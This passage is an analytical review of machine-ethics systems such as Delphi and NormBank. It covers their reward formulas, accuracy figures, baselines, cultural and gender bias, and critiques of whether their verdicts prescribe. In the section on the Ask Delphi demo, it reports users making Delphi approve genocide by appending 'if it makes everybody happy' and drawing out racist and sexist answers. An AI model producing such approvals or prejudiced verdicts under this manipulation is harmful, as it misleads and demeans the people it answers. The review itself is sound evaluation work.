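4. Delphi assigns probabilities to bad, okay and good for both descriptions.
5. The question earns a higher reward the more the two sets of probabilities differ.

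The difference is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/M(i)).

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose the question is who the coffee is for, and Delphi's probabilities for bad, okay and good are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for a toddler and 0, 0.1 and 0.9 for a colleague. The average M is 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, and the divergence is 0.9. If the question is about the time of day instead, the probabilities might be 0, 0.2 and 0.8 for the morning and 0, 0.1 and 0.9 for the afternoon. The divergence is only about 0.014, so the model learns to generate the question about who the coffee is for.

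Human raters compared ClarifyDelphi's questions with those from several other systems on 500 situations. They found its questions more relevant and informative, and better at prompting answers that could strengthen or overturn a judgement.

Delphi supplies the method's reward, so its mistakes affect which questions are rewarded. If Delphi judges eating with the left hand to be normal in both India and the United States, asking "Which country are you in?" gets almost no reward, even though the answer determines whether the act is normal.

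The other weakness is that the formula gives each invented answer a weight of one half, however unlikely it is. If only one cup of coffee in a hundred goes to a toddler, weighting the answers by their probability cuts the divergence from 0.9 to about 0.07. The question might still be worth asking, because giving coffee to a toddler is a more serious mistake than being slightly discourteous to a colleague. But deciding that means balancing probability against harm, and the reward includes neither.

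### Listing the conditions in advance

A clarifying question only helps if the user is there to answer it. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model to list contexts that make an act more or less acceptable, with a reason for each. For example, setting a fire is dangerous by default, but it is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge, or in a field of dry grass, where it could get out of control.

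The acts and their default judgements came from Social Chemistry 101, which also supplied most of Delphi's training data. GPT-3 wrote the first contexts, but only about half were valid. Rao and colleagues used human ratings to train a filter and then trained a smaller model on the contexts that passed. This model generated more contexts, the filter removed the bad and repetitive ones, and the next round of training used the rest. The final dataset has 578,000 contexts for 115,000 acts, and human raters judged 85.9% of a sample to be valid.

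The model trained on this dataset was less reliable when it was limited to its single best context for a new act. Human raters judged 71% of these contexts valid, compared with 56% of GPT-3's. The automatic filter rated 86% of the model's contexts valid, but the human rating is more trustworthy because the same filter had selected the model's training data.

This format suits a bare description better than NormBank's or Delphi's because it gives a default judgement, some of its exceptions and the reasons for them. It still doesn't show how common the exceptions are. The dataset has about five contexts per act, and the researchers deliberately asked for both kinds, so counting them wouldn't show this any more than counting NormBank's labels would.

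Rao and colleagues criticise NormBank for rigidly confining context to categories such as settings, roles and behaviours. A phrase like "when you're camping in a field of dry grass" is easier to write than to enter through menus. But NormBank's workers could type their own constraints, and often did. The fixed categories also let a program find every norm about waiters, which is much harder in free text.

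Ziems and colleagues also used NormBank to train models to write constraints for a given setting, behaviour and label. For leaving a backyard gate open, GPT-3's output was that this was expected of a homeowner. The output of BART, a smaller model trained on NormBank, added that the homeowner might be working outside, which explains why the gate is open. The models fill in some of the context, but a user still has to choose the setting.

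### Do newer models notice what is missing?

Unlike Delphi, general-purpose language models can answer at length, so they can say that a judgement depends on missing information. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could identify that information. Six models and a group of lay people were given 12 moral scenarios from published datasets and asked what else might be relevant to judging them. Other people then compared the responses in pairs. Four of the six models did significantly better than the lay respondents.

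The advantage was modest. DeepSeek V3 had the largest lead, with a log-odds coefficient of 0.22, which means assessors would prefer its answer to the lay answer about 55% of the time.

Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new scenarios that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant detail. This time, Gemini 1.5 Flash was the only model they reported as better than lay people at identifying missing information. Professional philosophers also did no better than lay people. The models may have done well at first partly because the published scenarios were in their training data. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

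The instructions also made the task easier by explicitly asking for missing information. A model that can list the relevant facts when asked may still judge "yelling" immediately if it isn't asked for them.

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning, would penalise an immediate verdict. Under its guidelines for writing marking criteria, a response should avoid unwarranted assumptions about background conditions, people's motives or their culture. If it has to assume something, it should state the assumption, and it may work out what would follow from different ones. It should also identify important defeaters, the facts that would overturn its conclusion. A good answer about mowing the lawn would mention the hour and the neighbours, so "It's expected" would score badly even if it is a sensible default.

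Even a capable model can't report that facts are missing if its instructions don't allow that answer. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses one prompt for items from "Norm Bank", apparently meaning the Commonsense Norm Bank, and another for posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The first prompt allows only "It's good", "It's wrong" or "It's acceptable". The second also allows INFO, which means the post leaves out details needed for a judgement.

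A model with fixed classes can also have a class for cases that need more information. The Allen Institute for AI, where many of Delphi's makers worked, has a demo that predicts who is in the wrong in an anecdote, and one of its classes is INFO. For an anecdote about someone who always forgets to text their friends back, INFO scores 0.23, compared with 1.15 for the author being in the wrong and 0.54 for nobody being in the wrong.

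It is hard to decide when INFO is the right answer, because every description leaves something out. One reasonable policy is to use it when no verdict is probable enough across the possible contexts. In the invented example of yelling, the most likely verdict had a probability of only 0.40, so INFO would be appropriate. Torturing a child gets the same verdict in practically every context, so asking for more information would be evasive. This policy again depends on P(c | a), which NormBank doesn't have. Delphi's class probabilities can't replace it. Delphi could assign a very high probability to heavy breathing being inappropriate because its training data contained few runners.

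## How accurate are they, and can their scores be compared?

A classifier trained on NormBank reached 75.4% accuracy, and Delphi reached 92.8%. The NormBank figure is the share of predictions that matched the dataset's labels, while Delphi's is the share of answers that human raters found plausible, so the gap doesn't show which system is better.

### The NormBank classifiers

Ziems and colleagues tested their three classifiers on 15,495 norms whose pairings of setting and behaviour did not appear in the training data.

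| Model | Parameters | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 11 million | 68.0 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 71.0 |
| BERT | 110 million | 72.1 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 74.6 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 73.3 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 75.4 |

For a label such as "expected", precision is the share of the model's "expected" answers that match the stored label. Recall is the share of stored "expected" norms that the model also labels "expected". F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

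RoBERTa's average recall is four points lower than its accuracy. The two would be identical if the average weighted each label by its frequency, so the average must weight the three labels equally, and the classifier must do better on the common labels than on the rare ones.

Ziems and colleagues list no baseline, such as the score for always choosing the most common label, but the released data allow a rough estimate. Of the first hundred rows, which are in no obvious order, 52 are "unexpected", 33 are "okay" and 15 are "expected". Always answering "unexpected" would therefore be right about 52% of the time, or between 42% and 62% if we treat the rows as a random sample. RoBERTa clearly learned something, but its accuracy should be judged against a baseline of about half.

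The test also required less generalisation than it could have, because both halves of a new pairing could have appeared in other pairings during training. Holding back whole settings from training, such as every norm about hospitals, would show whether the classifier works for an unfamiliar kind of place.

Ziems and colleagues consider this accuracy adequate for expanding NormBank automatically, which seems optimistic. If RoBERTa labelled 100,000 new combinations, about 25,000 of its labels would differ from a worker's, even if the combinations were no harder than those in the test.

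### What outside raters thought of the data

Ziems and colleagues also asked people to rate situations from NormBank alongside ones for which a language model had written the constraints. The raters judged four things:

- **Sensible:** all the constraints can be true at the same time.
- **Correct:** the constraints together make the norm label accurate.
- **Normative:** a constraint helps to express a human rule or expectation.
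- **Relevant:** a constraint relates to the norm without being redundant or tautologous.

The table gives the percentage that passed. BART is the smaller model trained on NormBank, and the row shows one of its best runs.

| Writer | Constraints per situation | Sensible | Correct | Normative | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormBank's workers | 2.68 | 82.5 | 55.0 | 72.9 | 81.7 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 2.34 | 95.0 | 61.1 | 91.8 | 87.8 |
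| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 5.31 | 87.3 | 49.0 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| BART | 1.62 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 91.9 | 97.0 |

The newer GPT-3 model scored higher than the workers on every measure, but its 6.1-point lead on correctness could be due to chance. Ziems and colleagues planned 300 ratings for each writer. If each figure comes from 300 separate situations, the margin of error for that lead is about eight points. The 19-point lead on whether constraints were normative is much harder to attribute to chance.

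GPT-3 may also have had an easier task. It only had to imitate the seven examples in its prompt, while NormBank's workers were told to be inventive and earned a bonus for every constraint. That would explain some of the workers' odd or unnecessary conditions.

Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements over correctness to differences in people's knowledge and outlook, which may stem from age, profession or worldview. In their example, one annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, probably because they knew of the tradition of Pithi Srang Preah. Another annotator, who didn't know of it, marked the same behaviour as unexpected. Here the stored label could be right, and a person might reject it only because they didn't know the tradition.

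This explanation must be true of some cases, but it probably isn't the main one. Raters also found 17.5% of the workers' situations not sensible, and worldview rarely affects whether two conditions can both be true. In one released row, about welcoming visitors to an art gallery, the same person must be both "gallery director" and "gallery staff", so a rater could reasonably wonder whether the worker meant OR.

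Raters may disagree with other rows because the labels are ambiguous. NormBank labels charging for museum admission as unexpected for the museum's director, presumably because someone else works at the till. A rater who considered whether a director may charge for admission would reject the label, and the disagreement would not be cultural.

The ratings also seem noisy. In one run, a small T5 model wrote an average of only 1.02 constraints per situation. A single constraint can hardly contradict itself, yet raters found 14% of these situations not sensible. Some raters were probably judging whether the constraint suited the behaviour rather than whether the situation contradicted itself.

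Researchers could separate these causes by having several people rate each situation and explain any rejections. "I've never heard of this custom" would support the explanation from Ziems and colleagues, while "these conditions conflict" would count against it. For now, the 55% casts some doubt on their claim that NormBank's norms have answers "that a majority can agree" on, since a majority of raters accepted little more than half.

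It also limits what the classifier's 75.4% can mean. Suppose raters would accept 55% of the stored labels in the test set. RoBERTa could then have given an acceptable label as rarely as 30% of the time, if its mismatches all fell on good labels, or nearly 80% of the time, if they all corrected bad ones. The published figures don't narrow this range.

### Where Delphi's 92.8% comes from

Delphi's 92.8% score is the share of its answers that a majority of three new crowdworkers judged plausible. It averages the results for two modes, acts and moral statements, with 1,000 examples from each. In their 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues instead describe the score as how often Delphi's predictions match crowdworkers' labels.

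| Model | Acts | Moral statements | Average | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 91.2 | 94.3 | 92.8 | Raters found the phrase plausible |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 83.9 | 81.6 | 82.8 | Raters found the phrase plausible |
| GPT-3, 3 examples | 77.2 | 73.1 | 75.2 | Raters found the phrase plausible |
| GPT-3, no examples | 52.3 | 68.1 | 60.2 | The class matched the stored label |

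These figures are from the 2022 revision by Jiang and colleagues and use the validation data, which developers consult while building a model. Delphi's average on the test data was 93.0%, so the choice of data set makes no practical difference here.

The 60.2% for GPT-3 without examples was measured differently, without anyone rating its phrases. Jiang and colleagues joined each act to a description of each class and chose the class for which GPT-3 gave the combined text the highest probability. This isn't quite the same as asking GPT-3 for a judgement.

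GPT-3 also did little better than always choosing the most common class, which scores 66.1% on acts and 50% on statements, or about 58% on average. GPT-3 scored two points higher overall but lower on acts. A like-for-like comparison would favour Delphi even more, because Delphi's class choices matched the stored labels 95.8% of the time on average.

By 2025, Jiang and colleagues had also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. They take this as evidence that general training doesn't give models enough moral sense and that developers have to teach it explicitly. But the older GPT-3 scored 82.8% after seeing 30 examples. Thirty examples can show a model what an answer should look like and where these crowdworkers drew the line between classes, but they can't teach it much about morality.

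Another result in the same article suggests that models can learn most of the task from relatively few examples. A model trained on 0.1% of the Commonsense Norm Bank, or about 1,400 items, reached 86.9% accuracy, and using all the data raised this to 93.2%.

### What merging two classes does

Delphi's accuracy on acts depends heavily on whether "positive" and "discretionary" count as different answers. With all three classes kept separate, Delphi matched the stored label for 80.4% of validation items and 79.6% of test items. When Jiang and colleagues merged those two classes, the same outputs scored 93.5% and 92.7%.

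In terms of 1,000 validation items, the change looks like this:

| Outcome | Items | Three classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the stored class | 804 | Correct | Correct |
| Confuses positive with discretionary | 131 | Wrong | Correct |
| Confuses negative with either of the others | 65 | Wrong | Wrong |

Two-thirds of Delphi's errors disappear when the positive and discretionary classes are merged. Delphi mistakes one of these classes for the other in about one in five of the items labelled positive or discretionary.

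Merging the positive and discretionary classes also makes guessing more successful. Always choosing the most common class would be right for 40.6% of the items on the three-class test and 66.1% on the two-class test.

Some of the errors removed by merging the good and discretionary classes are trivial. Delphi classes eating apples as discretionary, for example, which is hardly a serious mistake even though one could also call it good. The two-class score is probably more useful for a system that only has to avoid bad acts. But it doesn't measure whether Delphi can distinguish admirable acts from permissible ones, which is the main thing its class labels offer beyond a warning that an act is bad.

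### Test items that resemble the training items

Delphi's test items come from the same source datasets and templates as its training items, so the topics, phrasing and answer formats in the test resemble those in training. The score measures how well Delphi predicts judgements in this collection, but users' questions may be quite different.

There is no sign that Jiang and colleagues let rewordings of the same rule into both the training and test portions. The number of test items from each source is an exact multiple of the number of templates, as it would be if all versions of a rule stayed together. But this also means that the 98,740 test items about acts come from only about 25,300 source items, so a model that misunderstands one rule can get several test items wrong.

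Delphi's training and test data probably still overlap. The norms in Moral Stories come from Social Chemistry 101, so a story in the test portion may illustrate a rule that Delphi learned in training. Different workers also wrote similar rules about common subjects such as lying, lateness and noise. A useful model should apply what it has learned to similar cases, but the overlap makes the test easier than one with new subjects and new workers.

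Delphi was 88.7% accurate on the 259 situations that Jiang and colleagues wrote. The small drop suggests that Delphi wasn't just recognising the templates, although the same team wrote both the situations and the templates.

### Why 75% and 93% don't rank the two

RoBERTa's 75.4% is most comparable to Delphi's three-class score of about 80%, since both count exact matches among three labels. But even these two scores have different baselines, meaning the accuracy of always choosing the most common class, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of the baseline's errors that the model eliminates, (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the model's accuracy and b is the baseline accuracy.

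| Test | Accuracy | Baseline | Baseline errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, three norm labels | 75.4% | about 52% (estimated) | about 49% |
| Delphi, acts, three classes | 80.4% | 40.6% | 67% |
| Delphi, acts, two classes | 93.5% | 66.1% | 81% |
| Delphi, moral statements | 98.0% | 50.0% | 96% |

Delphi still scores higher after adjusting for the baseline, but the adjustment doesn't make the tests equally hard. NormBank's contrasting rows prevent a model from relying on the behaviour alone. In the Commonsense Norm Bank, the wording of the act is often enough to predict the judgement, because words like "stealing" and "helping" are strong clues.

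Delphi's 98% score on moral statements is an extreme case because the false statements are rules with their judgements reversed, such as "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend." Delphi only has to classify the reversed judgement as incorrect.

Scores also depend on the quality of the reference answers. If workers' labels are erratic, even a perfect judge of social norms will often fail to match them. NormBank's 55% suggests this is a serious problem for its test. Delphi's raters assessed the model's answers, not the stored ones, so their approval gives no comparable figure for the Commonsense Norm Bank.

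Delphi is also a far larger model than RoBERTa. Size alone may not explain much, because a version of Delphi built on the smaller T5-large scored 80.0% on the three-class test, only 0.4 points less than the full model. But the published scores don't show how well Delphi's underlying model would have done if it had been trained on NormBank.

A fairer comparison would train one model on equal amounts of each dataset and have new people answer both tests. If the model scored 75% on NormBank and people scored 70%, the model would be doing well at a task with unreliable answers. If people scored 95%, the model would have a lot of room to improve. This experiment would measure how difficult the two datasets are, but it couldn't show which gives better guidance, because "expected" and "positive" would still mean different things.

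### A possible shortcut in the "okay" rows

RoBERTa might classify some NormBank rows correctly only because it has learned that a long list of what a person is *not* usually means "okay", whatever is on the list. The "okay" rows seem to contain many such lists. In one, signing up for a boxing class is okay for someone who isn't a preschooler and has none of four illnesses, provided it isn't early morning or night.

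The annotation form would tend to produce this pattern. In the qualifying test's shrimp example, each of the four "unexpected" rows has one positive condition, and the only "okay" row has four negative ones.

The first hundred rows of the released data fit the pattern, though the sample is small:

| Norm label | Rows | With only one constraint | With at least one negative | With three or more negatives |
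|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | 52 | 31 | 11 | 2 |
| Okay | 33 | 12 | 15 | 7 |
| Expected | 15 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Negative constraints appear in 45% of the "okay" rows but only 21% of the "unexpected" ones. The number of constraints is also a clue to the label, since 31 of the 45 rows with a single constraint are "unexpected".

The clue isn't strong enough to explain RoBERTa's score by itself. A rule that answers "okay" when a row has three or more negatives and "unexpected" otherwise would get 57 of these hundred rows right, compared with 52 for always answering "unexpected". A trained classifier could combine the clue with others, such as which attributes workers tend to exclude, but to reach 75%, most of its improvement over 52% would still have to come from something other than the number of negatives.

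Ziems and colleagues report only overall scores for their classifiers, which can't reveal whether RoBERTa uses the shortcut. It therefore remains a hypothesis. Two experiments would go a long way towards settling it:

1. Replace every word in the constraints with a placeholder, remove the setting and behaviour, and keep only the number of constraints and whether each is positive or negative. Then train a new classifier on what is left. Its accuracy would show how much the form of a row gives away.
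2. Rewrite test rows without changing their meaning and see whether RoBERTa changes its answer. For example, "not an infant, toddler, preschooler or gradeschooler" could become "a teenager or an adult". The correct label would stay the same, so a change would suggest that the model had relied on the list of negatives.

It would also help to look at rows where the shortcut fails. One row, about getting a tattoo of a communist symbol in China, has the label "unexpected" and six negative constraints, five of them about age. A classifier that relied on the shortcut would tend to label it "okay".

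If RoBERTa uses the shortcut, it would probably be less accurate in practice. For example, a home robot might describe someone as an adult guest in a kitchen, but it would have no reason to add that the guest doesn't have malaria.

### How do newer models do?

RoBERTa, Delphi and GPT-3 are old systems, so their scores are poor evidence of what language models can do at the end of 2026. Researchers have since moved to harder questions. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on what a person should do next in a short first-person video. Caleb Ziems and Diyi Yang worked on both EgoNormia and NormBank.

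EgoNormia has 1,853 questions based on 1,077 videos. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. A model chooses the most appropriate of five actions and then the best justification for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always giving the same answer scored 25.3%.

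Rezaei and colleagues examined models' written reasoning on 100 tasks and attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misreading the videos. Models often chose an action that wasn't sensible in the situation or prioritized the wrong norm. Among the more accurate models, a larger share of the errors came from prioritizing the wrong norm.

The gap between models and people partly results from how Rezaei and colleagues chose the questions. They used language models to remove any question a model could answer without seeing the video. This ensured the test was about the scene, but it also removed many norms that models had already learned. Two people had to validate each remaining answer, and the researchers resolved any disagreements, which favours questions people agree on. The 53.7% is therefore a score on difficult cases and does not estimate how often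 a model misjudges everyday conduct.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newest of the other models tested date from 2025, so a current model might do much better. Some of the missing ability was easy to supply even then. When Rezaei and colleagues gave a model similar examples from EgoNormia to consult before it answered, its performance on unseen questions rose by 10%. GPT-3 had also improved when given thirty examples.

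To create plausible wrong answers for EgoNormia, Rezaei and colleagues changed details of the original situation and had a model propose actions that would suit the altered version. A wrong answer can therefore be a reasonable action that doesn't suit the scene in the video. NormBank used a similar method in reverse, with workers inventing circumstances to suit a given behaviour.

A current model's score on NormBank's own test set would be difficult to interpret. The data have been available since 2023, so the model may have seen the answers during training. Even if it hadn't, a low score could mean that the model judged the situations better than the workers did. To find out, researchers would need to collect labels from several new people for each test situation and score the model against those instead of the original worker's label.

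## Whose norms do they record, and can they guide conduct?

NormBank and Delphi mostly record what crowdworkers in the United States thought around the start of the 2020s. Both teams warn against treating the results as advice. Critics of Delphi reply that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is giving advice, even if its makers say otherwise. The same concern applies to NormBank once a program acts on its labels.

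### Who supplied the judgements

Ziems and colleagues drew NormBank's workers from English speakers living in the United States in 2022. They also surveyed every worker on political leaning and moral foundations (broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty) and released the answers with the dataset. Researchers could in principle use these answers to see whether conservatives and liberals write different norms. But the copy of NormBank on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, has no column identifying the worker, so researchers can't link a row to a worker's politics using that copy alone.

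Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to the workers behind the Commonsense Norm Bank, who had taken part in earlier projects. They had to rely on the demographic information in the source papers, which points to a mostly educated, white and American group. The 92.8% measures approval of Delphi's answers by people they recruited as raters without asking about age or gender.

The first version of the Delphi paper was less modest, using the word "diverse" sixteen times by Talat and colleagues' count. They asked whether this meant diverse opinions, people or texts, and found no evidence for the first two. They also pointed out that all the source datasets draw to some degree on Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population. This probably affects the choice of topics more than the verdicts, most of which came from crowdworkers. By 2025, Jiang and colleagues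 were describing their crowdworkers as "a limited slice" of the population and calling for broader data collection.

### Culture as a constraint, and culture in the wording

A NormBank worker can restrict a norm to one country or religion, and anyone reading the row can see the restriction, but the worker still has to know the custom. Of the first hundred rows on Hugging Face, eight name a country: the United Kingdom and the United States twice each, and China, Germany, Iran and Japan once each. Six of the eight therefore record American workers' ideas about norms in other countries.

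One of these rows labels wearing revealing clothes in a beauty salon as unexpected for a woman in Iran. Women's salons there are generally closed to men, and customers can take off their headscarves inside. Iran's dress laws are well known abroad, and the worker may have applied a rule for the street to a place where it matters much less. Another row labels sitting on the basement floor as expected for a renter having a candlelit dinner in Japan, which looks more like an American's idea of Japan than a Japanese person's account.

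Ziems and colleagues made a similar assumption in their own qualifying test, which told workers that Hinduism disallows shellfish. Many Hindus are vegetarian, but many others, especially in coastal parts of India, eat prawns.

Annotators disagreed about honouring ancestors at Cambodian New Year, and only one of them seems to have known the custom. Their disagreement was about a fact, which Cambodians could settle. A majority vote among American raters could easily get it wrong, because most of them won't have heard of the tradition. Such a vote is therefore most likely to reject the norms from which Americans would learn the most.

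NormBank rows that don't name a country cause a less obvious problem, because they formally apply everywhere. One row labels drinking alcohol at a pool "unexpected" for anyone under 21, and its worker specified that the location is the United States. Another labels it "okay" for a student over 21 to bring alcohol to a campus apartment, but gives no country. That row excludes a 19-year-old German student only because its worker had American law in mind.

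Delphi has to infer culture from the text, and it sometimes succeeds. Jiang and colleagues report that it labels greeting people with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But even when the user specifies India, its answer on eating with the left hand is the one an American might expect. Nothing in the output distinguishes the two cases, so users can't tell which answer to trust unless they already know the custom.

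### A man's earrings in church

In one released row, wearing earrings in a church or chapel is labelled "taboo" if the person is a man, with no other constraint. The row could record a norm, which is a rule that some group holds people to, or just a stereotype, which is a belief about what members of a group are like.

Some congregations disapprove of men's earrings, and many others don't care. The worker named no denomination, country or period, so the row covers every man in every church, and no one can check the claim. The worker may have meant only that few men wear earrings to church, which the definition of "unexpected" allows. The row is weak evidence of a norm, and a program that applied it to a particular man would be using a stereotype.

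Deleting every row that mentions gender wouldn't be a good remedy, because gender sometimes helps to describe the person a norm protects. For example, another row labels sexual innuendo on a building site as unexpected when a construction worker directs it at a woman who is uncomfortable.

Even a NormBank row that permits a behaviour can teach a model a bad norm. One row makes it okay for a young man to kiss someone on a running track under seven conditions, including that he isn't Muslim, that he is in the United States and that it is Pride Month. These conditions are sufficient for the kiss to be okay, so the row implies nothing about other months. But a classifier could still learn from it that such a kiss needs a special occasion.

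Ziems and colleagues report that 24% of norms have identity attributes. A footnote shows that they divided 40,000 by 169,000 norms, although the dataset they describe has 155,423. If all 40,000 are in the smaller set, the share is about 26%, but they don't explain which norms were left out.

The eight attributes they counted are country, age bracket, education, gender, race or ethnicity, religion, sexuality and social class. In the first hundred released rows, 28 have at least one of these attributes, and 12 of those have only age, as in the row about a toddler buying birth control. That small sample suggests that about 16% of norms involve an attribute other than age, with a margin of error from roughly 10% to 24%.

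NormBank's fixed fields make these norms easier to find than they would be in free text. Ziems and colleagues suggest that the people affected by a norm should have control over auditing it. They also made some constraints gender-neutral, with roles such as "cowboy or cowgirl". Nobody can list Delphi's norms about women or Muslims in this way, because they exist only in its parameters, so people have to find its prejudices by asking it questions.

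### What happened when the public asked

The Allen Institute for AI opened a public demo, Ask Delphi, on 14 October 2021. According to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, the institute intended it mainly for AI researchers, but it received three million unique queries within a few weeks. Many users were trying to make it fail. Delphi classified genocide as wrong, but some users found that it classified genocide as okay if they added "if it makes everybody happy". GeekWire reported that Delphi's accuracy was 92.1% in the laboratory and a little over 80% on the public's queries.

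The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan collected other examples in an article for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. Delphi labelled it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. It rated spending $15 million on their Christmas presents as okay, and gave a negative verdict only at $15 billion. Users also easily obtained racist and sexist answers. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards added terms with three boxes that users had to tick. By version 1.0.4 the potato verdict and some others had gone, though the terms included a warning that Delphi could still produce offensive statements.

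Allen and Karlan asked why the researchers hadn't foreseen this, given that Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day for similar reasons. They also complained that the Delphi paper ignored two decades of work on combining learned judgements with principles, including some of Allen's own. That complaint seems to have had some effect, or at least Jiang and colleagues address it in their 2025 article. They argue for such a combination and cite the book on machine morality that Allen wrote with Wendell Wallach.

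Yejin Choi, who led the project, told GeekWire that it was "an irrational response" to see Delphi as a new moral authority. Choi compared training it to teaching a child right from wrong, which doesn't make the child an authority over anyone. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but Delphi's judgements have reached three million strangers, far more people than a child's would.

### The human rights probe

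Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for bias more systematically with statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wrote 38 templates, such as "[identity] have the right to own property", and filled each with 213 identities, from "women" to "people from North Korea". This gave 8,094 prompts. They assumed that everyone should have all of these rights, and counted any disagreement in Delphi's answers as bias.

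Delphi failed on 1.3% of the prompts, or about 105. The errors were very uneven:

| Type of identity | Error rate | Some of those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 6.07% | Poor, homeless and wealthy people |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% | People from the Middle East and Africa |
| Country of origin | 1.81% | People from North Korea and Iran |
| Politics | 1.05% | Libertarians, Republicans |
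| Nationality | 0.97% | Cuban and foreign people |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.63% | Black and Indigenous people |
| Disability | 0.39% | Non-disabled people, people of short stature |
| Religion | 0.22% | Protestants |
| Appearance | 0.20% | Beautiful people |
| Gender, sexual orientation, personality | 0% | None |

Delphi's errors about wealthy, beautiful and non-disabled people look odd. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writers usually mention such privileges only to criticise them, so Delphi may have learned to associate the words with criticism.

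When the researchers added "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 16 prompts. They take this to mean that Delphi has learned people's aspirations as well as the state of the world. But the original wording, such as "people from North Korea have the right to" do something, could be a moral claim or a claim about what their government allows. A "no" may be correct on the second reading, so the version with "should" is the better measure of prejudice.

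The test is easy, though, because most people would agree that everyone should have basic rights, including many who are prejudiced in daily life. Delphi's perfect scores on gender and sexual orientation are compatible with the sexist answers it gave demo users, because the probe used only general declarations, while users could describe particular situations.

### Delphi+: correcting the data

Jiang and colleagues used the demo's failures to build a new version, Delphi+. They selected 78,131 queries from the demo, including about 13,000 related to gender, 16,000 to race and 30,000 to other identities. They showed each query and Delphi's answer to at least three crowdworkers and asked them to correct the answer if they thought it was wrong. This produced 200,000 question-and-answer pairs. They trained Delphi+ on these pairs and the Commonsense Norm Bank.

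Delphi+ failed on 0.7% of the human rights prompts in the original wording and 0.1% with "should", roughly half of Delphi's rates.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi+ as a step towards correcting popular judgements with principles of justice. Those principles guided only the choice of queries, and crowdworkers still decided the answers. The method can therefore fix Delphi's prejudices only where most workers don't share them.

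### Delphi-Hybrid: adding rules

Delphi-Hybrid brings in explicit principles. For an act such as "shooting a bear to save your child", it works in four steps:

1. GPT-3 rewords the description, and a parser splits it into parts such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi classifies the original, the rewordings and the parts.
3. COMET, a model of common-sense knowledge, generates likely causes and effects. A program searches these for words connected with ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and rules turn the results into further verdicts.
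4. The program links every pair of verdicts that conflict, and a solver chooses which verdicts to keep. The majority among those is the final answer.

Jiang and colleagues call the network of verdicts and conflicts a moral constraint graph. Let xᵢ be 1 if the solver keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and let wᵢ be the verdict's weight. The solver maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is 0 or 1 and xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

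The first sum rewards keeping verdicts. The second adds a point for each conflicting pair in which the solver drops at least one verdict. Delphi's verdicts on the original and its rewordings have a weight of 3, while its verdicts on the parts and the verdicts from the rules have a weight of 1.

Suppose Delphi approves of an act, and four rules that agree with one another condemn it. Keeping all five verdicts scores 7 points, with 3 for Delphi's verdict and 4 for the rules. Dropping Delphi's verdict scores 8, with 4 for the rules and 4 for the resolved conflicts. With only three rules, both options score 6, so in this simple case it takes four rules to overrule Delphi for certain.

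The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the demo, but 2.0% less accurate on the Commonsense Norm Bank. If these are percentage points, the hybrid would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 35% of queries were difficult ones. That is unlikely in ordinary use, but the trade-off may still be worthwhile because approving of genocide is a much worse mistake than misjudging a late text message.

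A person can also inspect the graph, see which rule produced a verdict and change that rule. But somebody has to choose the rules, which Jiang and colleagues had hoped to avoid by training a model on examples. They claim only that Gert's list shows such a system can work, not that it is the right list.

### Does a verdict prescribe?

Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive because it predicts what people think. Talat, Blix and colleagues reject that defence in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argue that a moral judgement ranks some acts or states of the world above others, so a system that produces one expresses how things ought to be and is therefore normative. They add that if Delphi's makers had only wanted to describe people's views, they should have compared their method with surveys, ethnographies and experiments, the usual tools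 for doing so.

Talat and colleagues also argue that averaging moral opinions can make a common prejudice count as the correct answer, because there is no way to check the result. In a famous contest, the average of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the truth, but this worked because the ox had a weight that someone could check. They give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is a majority view in some parts of Europe. Societies have abandoned views like this through argument, but a model that returns only a verdict gives no reasons that people could dispute.

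They also ask who is responsible for Delphi's verdicts. A crowdworker can in principle answer for their own judgement, but when Delphi combines many workers' judgements into a verdict on a new case, no worker made that verdict or even knows of it.

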